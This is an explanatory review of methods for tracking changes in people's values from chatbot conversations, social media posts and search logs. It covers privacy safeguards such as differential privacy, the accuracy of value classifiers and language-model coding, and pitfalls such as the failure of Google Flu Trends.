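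Even without turnover, totals can hide changes in individuals. If 300 of 1,000 users express security as a value in January, and 300 of the same 1,000 do so in June, nobody may have changed, or 100 people may have stopped expressing it while another 100 started. To tell these cases apart, the researcher must link each person's January and June texts.

In the 2026 pilot, each study drew its own random sample. Anthropic considers this a privacy protection because it makes it harder to identify people by combining studies. It would revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that follows people over time. Outside researchers can still compare new samples from different times. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after the release.

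The company must also select conversations the same way each time for samples to be comparable. For some of the 2024 analyses, Tamkin and colleagues picked Claude's replies at random and then retrieved the conversations containing them, which favoured long conversations because these contain more replies. For others, they picked conversations directly. If a company switched between these methods, values that appear mostly in long conversations would seem to rise or fall.

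A company could avoid the problem by calculating each person's change internally and publishing only the average and the spread. The Copilot study described earlier shows that company researchers can follow individuals over time. Anthropic also interviews Claude users, and its terms for sessions after 23 March 2026 let it analyse a repeat participant's answers together to see how their views change. Anthropic may also combine those answers with aggregated summaries of Claude use. This could eventually support a panel study of values, though only among people who volunteer for interviews.

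### What users expect

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. Nearly half had still discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances.

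Each respondent also judged 30 scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who obtained the data, why, from where, and under what safeguards. Respondents rated the use less appropriate if nobody had told them about it, if the data were not anonymous, or if personal details remained in the text. These effects were small, about one to four points on a 100-point scale. Ratings did not detectably differ by recipient or purpose, even between a university researcher and a large technology company.

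Safeguards did not make sharing acceptable either. The estimated rating was only 41, below the neutral point of 50, when a hospital asked for consent and then received anonymised conversations without personal details. However, the scenario did not say whether the person had agreed, so people who choose to donate their conversations may feel quite differently. These results give researchers good reason to ask first rather than assume that users will welcome a study because it is scientific.

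Chatbots may also share more data than users expect. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) entered a question about pregnancy tests into 20 popular chatbots. They found that 17 sent some information to at least one outside company, and three of them sent readable parts of the conversation. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a small study of ten computer science students, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) found that the students showed little concern for privacy until a notice pointed out personal details in their messages. People may therefore have written much of their chat history without considering who else could read it.

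### Beliefs as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, along with data on health, ethnic origin and several other characteristics, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, and scientific research that EU or national law permits under suitable safeguards.

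Inferences can fall under the same rule. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a value classifier could create sensitive data from harmless messages. If someone asks for fasting recipes, a quiet place to pray at work and advice on a traditional wedding, a high score for tradition attached to their account might reveal their religion, even if they never named it.

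It is less clear whether every value score counts as sensitive. Valuing stimulation seems very different from holding a philosophical belief, but a low score for universalism might suggest someone's political views. A cautious researcher would treat scores for individuals as sensitive and obtain explicit consent. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous results, such as the share of a large group that expresses tradition, but it does apply to calculating that share from identifiable records.

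ChatGPT already stores inferences of this kind in its "memories", short notes about a user that it can draw on in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 InVivoGPT donors. About 7% of the notes contained data covered by Article 9, and 54% of donors had at least one such note. Just over half of the notes recorded something psychological, such as a belief, desire or emotion. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the notes. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the notes, and its labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time on average.

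Donated histories can also contain sensitive facts about people who never consented, such as the father in the earlier example if his daughter donates her conversation.

### Recognising people from their text

Removing names does not make a text anonymous. Anyone can paste a quotation from a public post into a search engine and may find its author. Private conversations are harder to search for, but details that seem harmless on their own can identify someone in combination. In a set of one million users, suppose that one in 100 lives in a certain town, one in 200 is a vet and one in 50 has diabetes. If these facts are unrelated, only one person is likely to match all three:

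1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1

The risk of identifying someone grows as their history gets longer, because a person who mentions their town in March may mention their illness in October. The long histories that researchers need to study value change are therefore the hardest to anonymise.

Clio's group descriptions reduce this risk but don't set a mathematical limit on it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that a determined attacker could defeat its layered protections. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical on its real system. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks examining the results of the 2026 pilot and could not identify any users. Their audit is reassuring about those results, but it cannot guarantee that future ones will be safe.

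### Protecting users with random noise

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It requires a researcher to add enough randomness to a result that no single user can affect it much. For every possible set of results,

probability with the user's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. When ε is 1, including someone's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely or as unlikely.

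To publish how many users express security, a researcher can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which usually gives small numbers and occasionally larger ones. The typical size of the noise is

standard deviation = √2 × (largest change one user can cause) ÷ ε

If each user counts at most once and ε is 1, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 users. That is 0.014 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but 0.7 points in a group of 200, which is more than a year's change in Australian views on obedience. The difference between two periods has a standard deviation of two users, or one percentage point in the group of 200, because both counts contain noise.

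Results for small groups would be unreliable even without this protection. If half the people in a random sample of 200 express a value, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, five times the privacy noise in a single count. Privacy noise matters more when a researcher publishes many results about the same people, since each result reveals a little more about them. To publish monthly figures for two years and keep the total ε at 1, a simple approach is to give each month an ε of 1/24. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 34 users, which is 0.34 points in a group of 10,000 and 17 points in a group of 200. More refined methods need less noise, but measuring more often still increases it, as would publishing all ten of Schwartz's values each month.

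This is harder to apply to written descriptions than to counts. *Urania* (2025) presents a Clio-like system that adds noise to group sizes and writes descriptions from noisy keyword counts. However, it protects individual conversations rather than users, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out. Users in InVivoGPT average 461 conversations each. For a user with that many, an ε of 1 per conversation guarantees only an ε of 461 overall, which is no meaningful protection. Counting each user once solves this problem but discards information about how often that user expresses a value.

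## Reading values in social media histories

To turn people's dated posts into value scores, researchers can count words from a list, train a model to predict questionnaire answers, train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, or ask a language model to apply definitions of the values. Researchers developed all four methods mainly to compare people or texts, and few have checked whether any of them detects change.

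An invented post by a Reddit user called Tom illustrates how the methods differ: "My brother's only goal is money. I turned down a promotion so I can drive Mum to church on Sundays. I don't even believe in it, but she'd be lonely on her own." Most readers would probably say Tom appeals to benevolence, since he puts his mother's need for company ahead of his career.

### Word lists

A value dictionary assigns words to values, and a program counts how often each value's words appear. The Personal Values Dictionary covers Schwartz's ten values. Its makers drew on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note in *Whose Values?* (2026).

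The dictionary lists "goal" under self-direction and "money" under power (Ye, Xie and colleagues, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, 2025). Tom would therefore score on both values because of a sentence about his brother. If the list also had "church" under tradition, he would score on that too, although he doesn't believe. The count would miss benevolence unless the list had a word like "lonely" under it.

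The method assumes that people use a value's words more often when they care about that value, whoever they are writing about and whether or not they approve. This may hold roughly across thousands of posts, but it is a risky assumption when comparing different periods, because events also change which words people use. For example, if the word list for security had included "mask", the security score would have jumped in 2020 because of the pandemic.

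Word lists do have an advantage for long time series, because the same text always gets the same score and anyone can look up which words produced a trend.

### Models trained on questionnaire answers

A researcher can instead collect posts and questionnaire answers from the same people and train a model to predict the answers from the posts. The answers are labels for the person, so the model gives Tom a score without classifying what any single post expresses.

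For *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users* (2020), Silva, Lo and Lim recruited 125 undergraduates in Singapore, who completed Schwartz's 56-item survey and supplied 383,335 Facebook posts from 2007 to 2018. For each of five broad values, the researchers trained models to tell the top half of students from the bottom half, based on the frequencies of word categories such as family, religion and anger. They added words from Singlish, the local English-based creole, and let the prediction for one value influence the predictions for the others.

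Silva and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random student from the top half above a random student from the bottom half, so guessing would score 0.5. Their best model, which also used the text of students' profiles, scored between 0.72 and 0.87. IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial tool, scored between 0.47 and 0.59 on the same students. A method from an earlier study of Reddit users, retrained on the students' posts, did about as badly. Silva and colleagues chose the number of word categories by testing on these same 125 people, so the figures for their own model are probably somewhat too high. The IBM tool's poor result is still a reason to be cautious about applying a model to a community it wasn't trained on.

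In the Singapore data, students who prioritized conservation tended to use more words about health, home, religion and family, so Tom's post would raise his conservation score. If he only began the Sunday drives when his father died last year, the rise would reflect a change in his circumstances, and his priorities might be the same as before.

The model cannot learn this difference from its training data. Each student answered the questionnaire once, and that answer served as the label for up to a decade of posts, so the data never contain one person with two different scores. Silva and colleagues justify using one answer on the grounds that values are fairly stable, which is reasonable when comparing students. Training a model to measure change would require people who answered the questionnaire at least twice, including some whose answers changed.

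### Classifiers and the Reddit values study

A value classifier is trained on labelled texts. People read posts or arguments and label each one with the values it expresses, and a model learns to reproduce those labels. This approach assumes that the labelled texts resemble the ones the researcher wants to study.

Borenstein and colleagues trained their classifiers on two existing collections, one of short social scenarios and one of arguments, and then applied them to Reddit. Their method has three steps:

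1. A relevance model estimates, separately for each of the ten values, the probability that a text expresses it.
2. Where that probability exceeds 0.5, a stance model estimates whether the text favours or opposes the value, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. The researchers average both sets of scores over all the texts from a community.

The relevance model might well label Tom's post as relevant to both benevolence and tradition. The stance model would then have to classify someone who goes to church every week without believing as either for or against tradition.

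The researchers took eight months of Reddit data, dropped texts with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes, and kept at most 1,000 texts from each community. The paper gives the total as over six million posts in one place and nine million posts and comments in another.

Because random posts rarely express any of Schwartz's values, Borenstein and colleagues tested the relevance model on sets of three texts for which it had high, medium and low confidence. Three people ranked the texts in each set by how strongly they related to a given value. The annotators' rankings correlated at 0.63 with one another on average, and the model's ranking correlated at 0.51 with their combined ranking. The model was better at picking the most relevant text than at ordering all three, and better on security than on self-direction.

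Stance was also hard to judge. Two annotators agreed only moderately, and after they had settled their differences, the stance model reached an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. These results are good enough to find communities with very different values. A shift of a percentage point or two within one community is much harder to measure, and classifier errors can bias the estimate even in a huge sample.

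Many of the results are plausible. Communities with similar descriptions or overlapping members had more similar value profiles than random pairs did. Users in the forums of more religious US states expressed tradition more often, with a correlation of 0.63. Across 32 countries, however, the Reddit scores had almost no relation to questionnaire scores. The general religion forum unexpectedly scored as negative towards tradition, as the atheist forum did. Perhaps people go there to argue about religious customs, or perhaps the stance model misclassified their posts.

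Subject matter also strongly affected the scores. Forums for debate and personal stories expressed the most values overall, while those for growing crystals and identifying fish expressed some of the fewest. If Tom switches from posting about crystals to posting about politics, a classifier will record an increase in nearly every value, whether or not his values have changed. The upvote filter could cause a similar problem in a longer study, because more posts pass a fixed threshold as a community's audience grows.

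Researchers also use classifiers to build profiles of individual users. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier project that profiled 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments and found that differences between users' profiles were associated with how much they disagreed. In *ValueGraph*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) average ten moral scores over all of a user's posts to help detect political stances and automated accounts. They treat these profiles as noisy signals rather than as the users' true values. Averaging over all posts reduces the noise but discards the dates. Researchers could calculate a separate profile for each year, but each would be based on fewer posts and be noisier.

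### Language models with definitions

Recent studies often describe the task to a general language model instead of training one for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o to code posts for the nineteen refined values, giving it a few labelled examples. Such a model can process Tom's post as a whole. It would probably mark caring as strongly expressed, attribute the goal and the money to his brother, and perhaps record that Tom turned down a chance of achievement.

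*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 16 datasets covering several theories of morals and values. For moral categories such as care and fairness, asking the model about all of them at once worked better than asking about each in turn. Adding definitions to that prompt brought no significant further gain, probably because the model had already learned the terms.

Accuracy varied greatly with the type of text. On one set of texts labelled with Schwartz's values, the prompted models were right 87% of the time. On short social scenarios, the better of the two main models correctly chose between "supports", "opposes" and "unrelated" 64% of the time. On arguments from the United States, the best F1 score was only 0.44, though this beat a classifier trained on such arguments. If people move from long arguments to short remarks over the years, a classifier's accuracy may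 change too.

The researchers also ran the method on a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, and it linked 17 items to more than one value. It assigned an item about curiosity to both self-direction and stimulation, which sit next to each other on Schwartz's circle. If carefully written questionnaire items overlap this much, ordinary posts will too.

This approach assumes that the model applies a word like "tradition" as the researcher would, and that it will continue to do so. A company may replace its model halfway through a project, and the new one may label the same posts differently. To compare two periods, a researcher should label all the posts with the same version of the model and the same prompt.

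### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), the method that Ye and colleagues developed, uses language models to measure a person's values from long texts. One model breaks the text into short statements about how the author sees the world, which the researchers call perceptions. From Tom's post it might produce "giving up a promotion to keep his mother company" and "disapproval of a life spent pursuing money". A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose, decides whether each perception is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score for a relevant perception is

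score = probability of support − probability of opposition

and the person's score for a value is the average over all relevant perceptions. In a test on items from existing questionnaires, the second model was right about relevance 90% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time.

Ye and colleagues then applied GPV to 791 blogs. They report that 86.6% of 48,888 measurements were consistent with the blogger's overall score, and call this stability. However, each overall score is an average of the same measurements they compared with it. Bloggers also tended to support the same values. Average scores for both men and women were positive for all ten values except conformity. In such data, measurements would often match the overall score even if GPV could barely tell one blogger from another. The test also did not compare earlier posts with later ones, so it is not evidence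 that the scores are stable over time.

GPV's scores had almost no relation to those from the Personal Values Dictionary, with correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 between matching scores for the four higher-order groups. Ye and colleagues count these correlations as support for GPV because they are positive, and give an example of a passage that the dictionary clearly misreads. But with correlations this low, the two methods could easily give different answers about which bloggers value security most, or whether bloggers have come to value it more. Men's and women's scores differed in the directions that earlier questionnaire research would predict, but only by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bloggers did not answer a questionnaire for this study, so its results can't establish which method is closer to their own priorities.

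### Readers disagree about values

Methods that rely on labels need some agreement about what a post expresses. Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and recruited 1,079 people to rate them. After a short training and a test, each person rated 30 posts for all nineteen values on a scale from 0 to 6. The final set contained 5,211 posts, typically with six raters each.

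One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, the correlation between two people's ratings averaged only 0.201.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
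| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

Correlation is a strict measure of agreement here because most ratings are zero. If two readers each see a single but different value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave out these cases of perfect agreement. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

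To build the personalised model, the researchers asked 51 people to rate the same 30 posts and chose the 25 questions where differences between their answers were most informative. Everyone in the main study also answered these questions. A statistical model then combined each person's answers with the trained GPT-4o's ratings to predict how that person would rate a new post. For example, one reader of Tom's post may see tradition in a son taking his mother to church, while another sees only kindness, and the model is meant to predict both readings.

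This is useful for software that ranks posts for a particular reader. It is less useful for tracking Tom, because it describes his readers' perceptions rather than his priorities. Measuring change requires one fixed standard, even if some readers would dispute it.

The study also suggests how a false trend could arise. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, people's own priorities predicted how readily they saw the value in posts. If one group of annotators labels posts from 2020 and another group, who care more about security, labels posts from 2025, security may appear to rise even if the posts from both years express it equally. A simple precaution is to mix posts from both years, hide the dates, and give them to the same annotators.

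### Mukta and colleagues' studies of change

Very few researchers have tried to track Schwartz's values in the same social media users over time. Mukta, Ali and Mahmud (2019) describe *Temporal modeling of basic human values from social network usage* as the first study to investigate whether social media use can reveal changes in a person's value priorities. Their model treats each person's value scores as a time series. In a test on 726 Facebook users, it was significantly more accurate than a hidden Markov model, a standard method that represents a person as moving between a few unobserved states.

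They also report validating changes in users' values with a questionnaire, which makes this the most relevant study so far. But a questionnaire can establish change only if the same people answer it at the start and end of the period, and the abstract doesn't specify whether they did or how many time points the study used.

Mukta, Sakib and colleagues' *Predicting Users' Value Changes by the Friends' Influence from Social Media Usage* (2021) examines whether friends change each other's values. The researchers collected data from 275 Facebook users and their networks. They divided each history, which covered seven to ten years, into six-month segments, giving 14 to 20 time points per person. They used IBM's Watson tool to calculate the value scores for each segment.

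The researchers then applied a bounded confidence model, which comes from research on how opinions spread. It assumes that people move towards a friend's position only if the two are already fairly close:

new score = old score + 0.4 × (friend's score − old score), if the gap is below a threshold

Suppose Tom scores 0.50 on some value, a close friend scores 0.70, and the threshold is 0.25. The gap of 0.20 is below the threshold, so Tom's score moves to 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.58. If the friend scored 0.90, the gap would exceed the threshold and Tom would stay at 0.50. The study included up to five close friends for each user and estimated the threshold with machine learning.

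Mukta and colleagues report a mean squared error of about 0.0034, which they consider outstanding. This is weaker evidence than it appears. In the body of the paper, this is the error in predicting the threshold, and one input to that prediction is the user's score in the next period, which the model is supposed to forecast. The paper also doesn't compare the model with the simplest forecast, that each person's score will stay the same. Since values change slowly, that forecast might do very well.

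The scores are also doubtful. Users never completed a values questionnaire, so the study treats the Watson scores as correct, although the same tool did little better than guessing on the Singapore students. Even the most active user had only 237 comments, or at most about 17 per segment, in addition to statuses and shares. Much of the change in scores between segments could therefore be noise.

Even if the scores were accurate, friends' values might change together for reasons other than influence. People choose friends who resemble them, and friends live through many of the same events. The study therefore tests prediction from Facebook text and does not establish that anyone's values changed or that friends caused the change.

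### Political and moral language on Reddit

Longitudinal studies of Reddit are larger and cover more years, but they mostly measure political language or activity. Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026), in *When Words Divide*, analysed 4.8 million posts and comments written between 2008 and 2023 in two left-leaning and two right-leaning American communities. They divided these years into 11 periods to see whether the two sides had come to use political words differently.

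They tagged each of 850 political words by the side that used it, then trained a model that gives similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. The distance between the lists for the left's and the right's versions of a word shows how differently the two sides use it. For example, the right discussed "lockdown" mainly alongside government restrictions, and the left mainly alongside public health.

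The distance grew significantly over time for 119 words and shrank for five, while 566 showed no clear trend. The rest were too rare to test. If no word had a real trend, roughly 17 words would still pass the 5% significance threshold in each direction by chance, so 119 is far more than chance would explain.

The communities' language almost certainly diverged, but the released data contain no user identifiers, and the analysis compares communities rather than people. Texts from the right-leaning communities quadrupled from about 296,000 in 2019 to 1.19 million in 2020, so newcomers may account for much of the divergence. Waller and Anderson, who could follow users, found that existing users generally became more polarized only in 2016. Neither study gave users a questionnaire. Using "poverty" in different contexts may reflect different values, different beliefs about what causes poverty,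 or both.

Age is another possible source of turnover. Chang, Patel and Razi (2026), in *Adolescence to Adulthood Online*, analysed 443,856 posts from 2010 to 2023 by users who gave their age as between 11 and 24, and described how topics and language varied between age groups over that period. Stated ages let a researcher compare 16-year-olds in different years, which removes the effect of a changing mix of ages, although the kind of 16-year-old who uses Reddit may also change from year to year.

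*Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) tracks the stances of individual prominent public figures and tests its model by forecasting them. The model beat a simple baseline and, over some time spans, standard forecasting methods. The paper notes that stances on social media differ from the private attitudes people report in surveys, so a model that forecasts a politician's posts well may not describe what the politician believes.

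Reddit's ChangeMyView forum is a rare record of when people think they have changed their minds. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022) uses deltas to date opinion changes on social and political topics, and examines users' comments from up to a year before and after. A similar study could test whether the values people express also change and whether the change lasts, though people can change their opinion about a policy without changing their values.

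Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, measured values on this forum, but only within single conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the nineteen values in exchanges from 2013 to 2015, and compared the values that each commenter and original poster expressed. In a sample of 135 posts, the distance between the two people's values in the opening exchange did not significantly predict a delta, but the distance by the end did. Each additional standard deviation of distance at the end was associated with about 32% lower odds of a delta. Successful exchanges were also longer, and the researchers did not adjust for length because they thought it might be part of how persuasion works.

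They interpret this pattern as a sign that persuasive commenters increasingly emphasise what matters to the other person as the conversation goes on. In a larger sample of 704 commenters, they found no significant evidence that successful persuasion involved a greater departure from the values a commenter usually expressed. If their interpretation is right, people adjust which values they express to suit their audience within a few replies. Tom might stress kindness in a forum for carers and independence in a forum for career advice. A researcher who compared his posts before and after he switched forums could wrongly conclude that his priorities had changed.

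## Reading values in search logs

People often adapt what they write to their readers, as commenters on ChangeMyView seem to do. People have no such readers when they search, so they may be franker about what they care about. However, very few studies have directly measured value change in search data. Most researchers have tracked something narrower, such as racial prejudice, interest in religion or concern for the environment.

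### What a search index contains

A search engine's log typically records the words of each query, the time, a rough location, an identifier for the user or device, and the links clicked. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (Bhuiya, Ali and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google and Bing do not publish their logs. Most researchers therefore use Google Trends, a free service with data from 2004 onwards. Its data are grouped by place rather than by person, so outsiders cannot tell whether individuals changed or different people began using the search engine.

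Google describes how it builds the index:

1. It takes a sample of searches and removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time.
2. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period.
3. It rescales the results from 0 to 100. On a chart of one term over time, the highest point becomes 100, as Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* explains.

index = 100 × term's share of searches ÷ highest share on the chart

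Suppose a term accounts for 2 million of 1 billion searches in 2010 and 3 million of 3 billion in 2020. The count has risen by half, but the share has fallen from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the index drops from 100 to 50. If a crisis then pushes the share to 0.4% in 2021, that year becomes 100, and the figures for 2010 and 2020 fall to 50 and 25. A researcher who joins charts downloaded at different times without correcting for this rescaling will create false jumps.

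Google also adds random noise to protect privacy and shows rare terms as zero. A value that people express in many unusual ways could be almost invisible in the index.

### Environmental concern and the growing web

A fall like the one in this example has been the subject of a real dispute. *Google search patterns suggest declining interest in the environment* (McCallum and Bury, 2013) started with six broad words, including "environment" and "wildlife", added popular related phrases, such as "endangered species" and "climate change", and excluded terms with too little data. Between 2004 and 2010, the index for "environment" fell from 79 to 39. Most other terms fell too, although "climate change" rose from 26 to 63.

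McCallum and Bury concluded that the public was losing interest in the environment. They did not test the trend against a survey covering the same years. Their main outside support was earlier research that found young people becoming less environmentally conscious between 1976 and 2005, a period that barely overlaps with the search data.

Another researcher compared searches for environmental terms with searches for unrelated ones. Searches for computer science and astrophysics terms had declined about as much as those for environmental terms, while searches for leisure terms had risen. This was probably because people had started using the web for more kinds of entertainment, which reduced every other topic's share of searches.

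In *Public interest in the environment is falling* (2014), McCallum and Bury replied that policy depends on the proportion of the public who care, not on their number. But the index measures a share of searches rather than people, so someone who keeps looking up wildlife twice a month but starts searching for films every evening lowers it without losing interest in wildlife. According to Mongabay's *Google searches reveal public interest in conservation is rising* (2018), Burivalova, Butler and Wilcove also criticised the use of unadjusted figures and found that interest in conservation was rising.

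### Prejudice that people hide from interviewers

One argument for using search logs is that people search in private for things they won't admit to in a survey. Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, notes that more American searches included the word "porn" than "weather", though only about 20% of Americans told the General Social Survey that they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Searchers also have a reason to type what they actually want to find.

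Stephens-Davidowitz measured racial prejudice by the percentage of an area's searches between 2004 and 2007 that contained the best-known anti-Black slur. He used only the most prominent word, to limit his freedom to choose terms that fitted the results. He treated the spelling common in rap lyrics as a different word. About a quarter of the searches he counted also included the word "jokes". He left out later years because dislike of Barack Obama could have prompted people to search for the slur.

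Across 44 states and Washington, DC, this measure correlated at 0.6 with the share of white survey respondents who supported a ban on interracial marriage. It also predicted where Obama did worse in 2008 relative to John Kerry, the previous Democratic candidate. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that Obama would have won another 4.2 percentage points of the national vote if prejudice everywhere had been as low as in the most tolerant areas.

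An article in The New Republic attributed much of this pattern to the Democrats' long decline in the South and Appalachia. That explanation is less convincing because Stephens-Davidowitz had adjusted for long-term voting trends and also found that, in states with high search rates, white voters supported Obama less than Hillary Clinton when polls matched each of them against the same Republican. The advantage of search data over surveys is more doubtful. Two survey-based studies cited by The American Prospect estimated that prejudice lost Obama about five points, although not all the estimates compared his result with the same hypothetical election.

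These tests compare places, and Stephens-Davidowitz discusses change over time only briefly, in footnotes. The slur's share of searches was roughly constant from 2004 to 2008, apart from spikes such as those after Hurricane Katrina and on Election Day in 2008. It was then about 20% lower during Obama's presidency. Prejudice may have declined, but growth in other kinds of searches could also have lowered the share. State search rates before and after 2008 correlated at 0.94, but this does not show which explanation is right, because a proportional fall in every state would leave the correlation unchanged.

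*Do economic downturns fuel racial animus?* (2020) provides better evidence of change because it compares states over the same years, which should mostly cancel out national growth in other searches. The states that depended most on manufacturing and real estate, which suffered badly in the Great Recession, had the largest increases both in searches for an anti-Black slur and in hate crimes against Black people. Few studies in this field check a measured change against outside data, as this one does with hate crimes. Still, prejudice is an attitude towards a group rather than a broad value, and an increase during a recession may not last.

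### Prayer and religious interest

*In crisis, we pray* (Bentzen, 2021) measures searches for prayer as a share of all Google searches. Across 107 countries, this share rose by 30% in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, to the highest level on record.

*In COVID We Trust*, a study of Italian regions, argues that this increase does not by itself show a general rise in religious interest. People had more free time, and those who could not go to church may have looked for an alternative online. A woman who had prayed with her congregation every Sunday might search for the same prayers at home, with no change in how much she valued tradition.

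*Understanding the role of religion in shaping cross-national and domestic attitudes* checks searches for religious terms against established sources, using "Bible" across American media markets and "Ramadan" across countries. These checks support comparisons between places, but they don't establish that a rise in searches for either term means people have become more religious.

*Searching for salvation* used actual search logs, in five sets of more than a million queries each, and found no evidence of a decrease in religious searching among Americans between 1997 and 2005. In surveys, the share of American adults who called themselves Christian fell from 86% in 1990 to 77% in 2001. The periods only partly overlap, and people can leave a religion while remaining curious about it. The population of web users also changed greatly in those years, which could have hidden a decline.

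### Why a query is not an endorsement

People search for things they dislike or fear as well as things they value. *Understanding the role of religion* found that people in religiously conservative parts of the United States were more likely to disapprove of homosexuality, abortion and pornography, but that searches for these topics were more common there. The people who disapproved may not have been the people who searched. Even so, a researcher who treated the searches as approval would have wrongly ranked these areas as more approving than others.

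More specific wording can narrow the possible motives for a search. *Will I die of coronavirus?* tracked searches for "will I die from coronavirus", on the reasoning that the first person and future tense indicate worry about oneself. An earlier study used "will I get deported" in the same way. This is a sensible way to measure fear, but someone who gives security a low priority can still be frightened by a pandemic.

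News can cause large spikes in searches. Evan Soltas and Stephens-Davidowitz, quoted in *Googling Hate* (2015), chose common searches that imply hostility to Muslims, such as "I hate Muslims". Between 2004 and 2013, anti-Muslim hate crimes were more frequent in weeks when these searches were more common, so the searches reflected some real hostility. But after the Paris attacks of 2015, the searches became ten times as common within a week, which is faster than broad values change.

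Searches may be better evidence of what is on people's minds. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) cites a comparison with Gallup polls in which searches accurately tracked how prominent political and economic issues were. Bhuiya and colleagues also say they are studying attention. They sorted the questions in Google's annual "Year in Search" lists by subject, using lists from 2011 to 2025 covering an average of 52 countries a year. The share of questions about health rose by 12.7 percentage points in the first year of the pandemic, and the share about politics rose by 6.3 points with the war in Ukraine. The lists favour searches that rise rapidly, so a gradual shift in values might never appear in them.

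People may also search for the same word for unrelated reasons. McCallum and Bury found a peak in searches for "extinction" in 2007, when the film *Resident Evil: Extinction* came out. In Stephens-Davidowitz's data, the most common search related to "God" was for the video game *God of War*, yet searches for "God" still explained 65% of the variation between states in belief in God, presumably because gamers added a similar share of searches in each state. But a new game would raise searches in every state at once, so a word that is useful for comparing places can still give misleading results about change over time.

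Google's "topics" reduce this problem by grouping related queries across languages and phrasings, as *Endorsing narratives of white replacement* explains. The researcher then depends on Google to keep the grouping consistent.

Broad values such as universalism are also hard to measure because a few search terms have to represent many concerns. Even for environmental concern alone, McCallum and Bury's index for "pollution" fell from 74 to 22 while "climate change" rose, so the choice of terms could determine whether concern appears to rise or fall. In *Measuring Christian Religiosity by Google Trends*, Yeung (2019) combined ten comparisons between religious and non-religious topics. Combining them makes the measure less dependent on one word, and comparing topics with each other removes the effect of growth in total searches, but the method does not remove spikes or changes in meaning.

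### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its developers wanted to match official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) but publish sooner. At the peak of the 2012–13 winter flu season, its estimate was 2.3 times the official figure, according to an investigation by David Lazer and three colleagues. Its estimates were also too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

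Part of the problem was how the developers chose the terms. They searched 50 million queries for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, which, like flu, has a winter season. The original model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model that year.

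The later errors probably came more from changes in the search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone who had typed a general flu query to look up treatments. In 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches even if no more people had flu. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in the 2012–13 season, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates.

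Flu Trends' average error was more than 50% larger than that of a simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier reports. Combining the two cut the forecast's error by about a quarter, so the searches did contain useful information.

Values are harder to track than flu. Most countries have only a few survey waves since 2004, so a researcher who looks for queries that match them will find far more accidental matches than the flu team did. The CDC's weekly reports also exposed the flu model's errors fairly quickly, whereas an error in a values index could go unnoticed for years until the next survey. Even with official records to check against, Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017), in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, found that searches for systematically collected suicide-related terms in four countries were a poor guide to changes in suicide rates.

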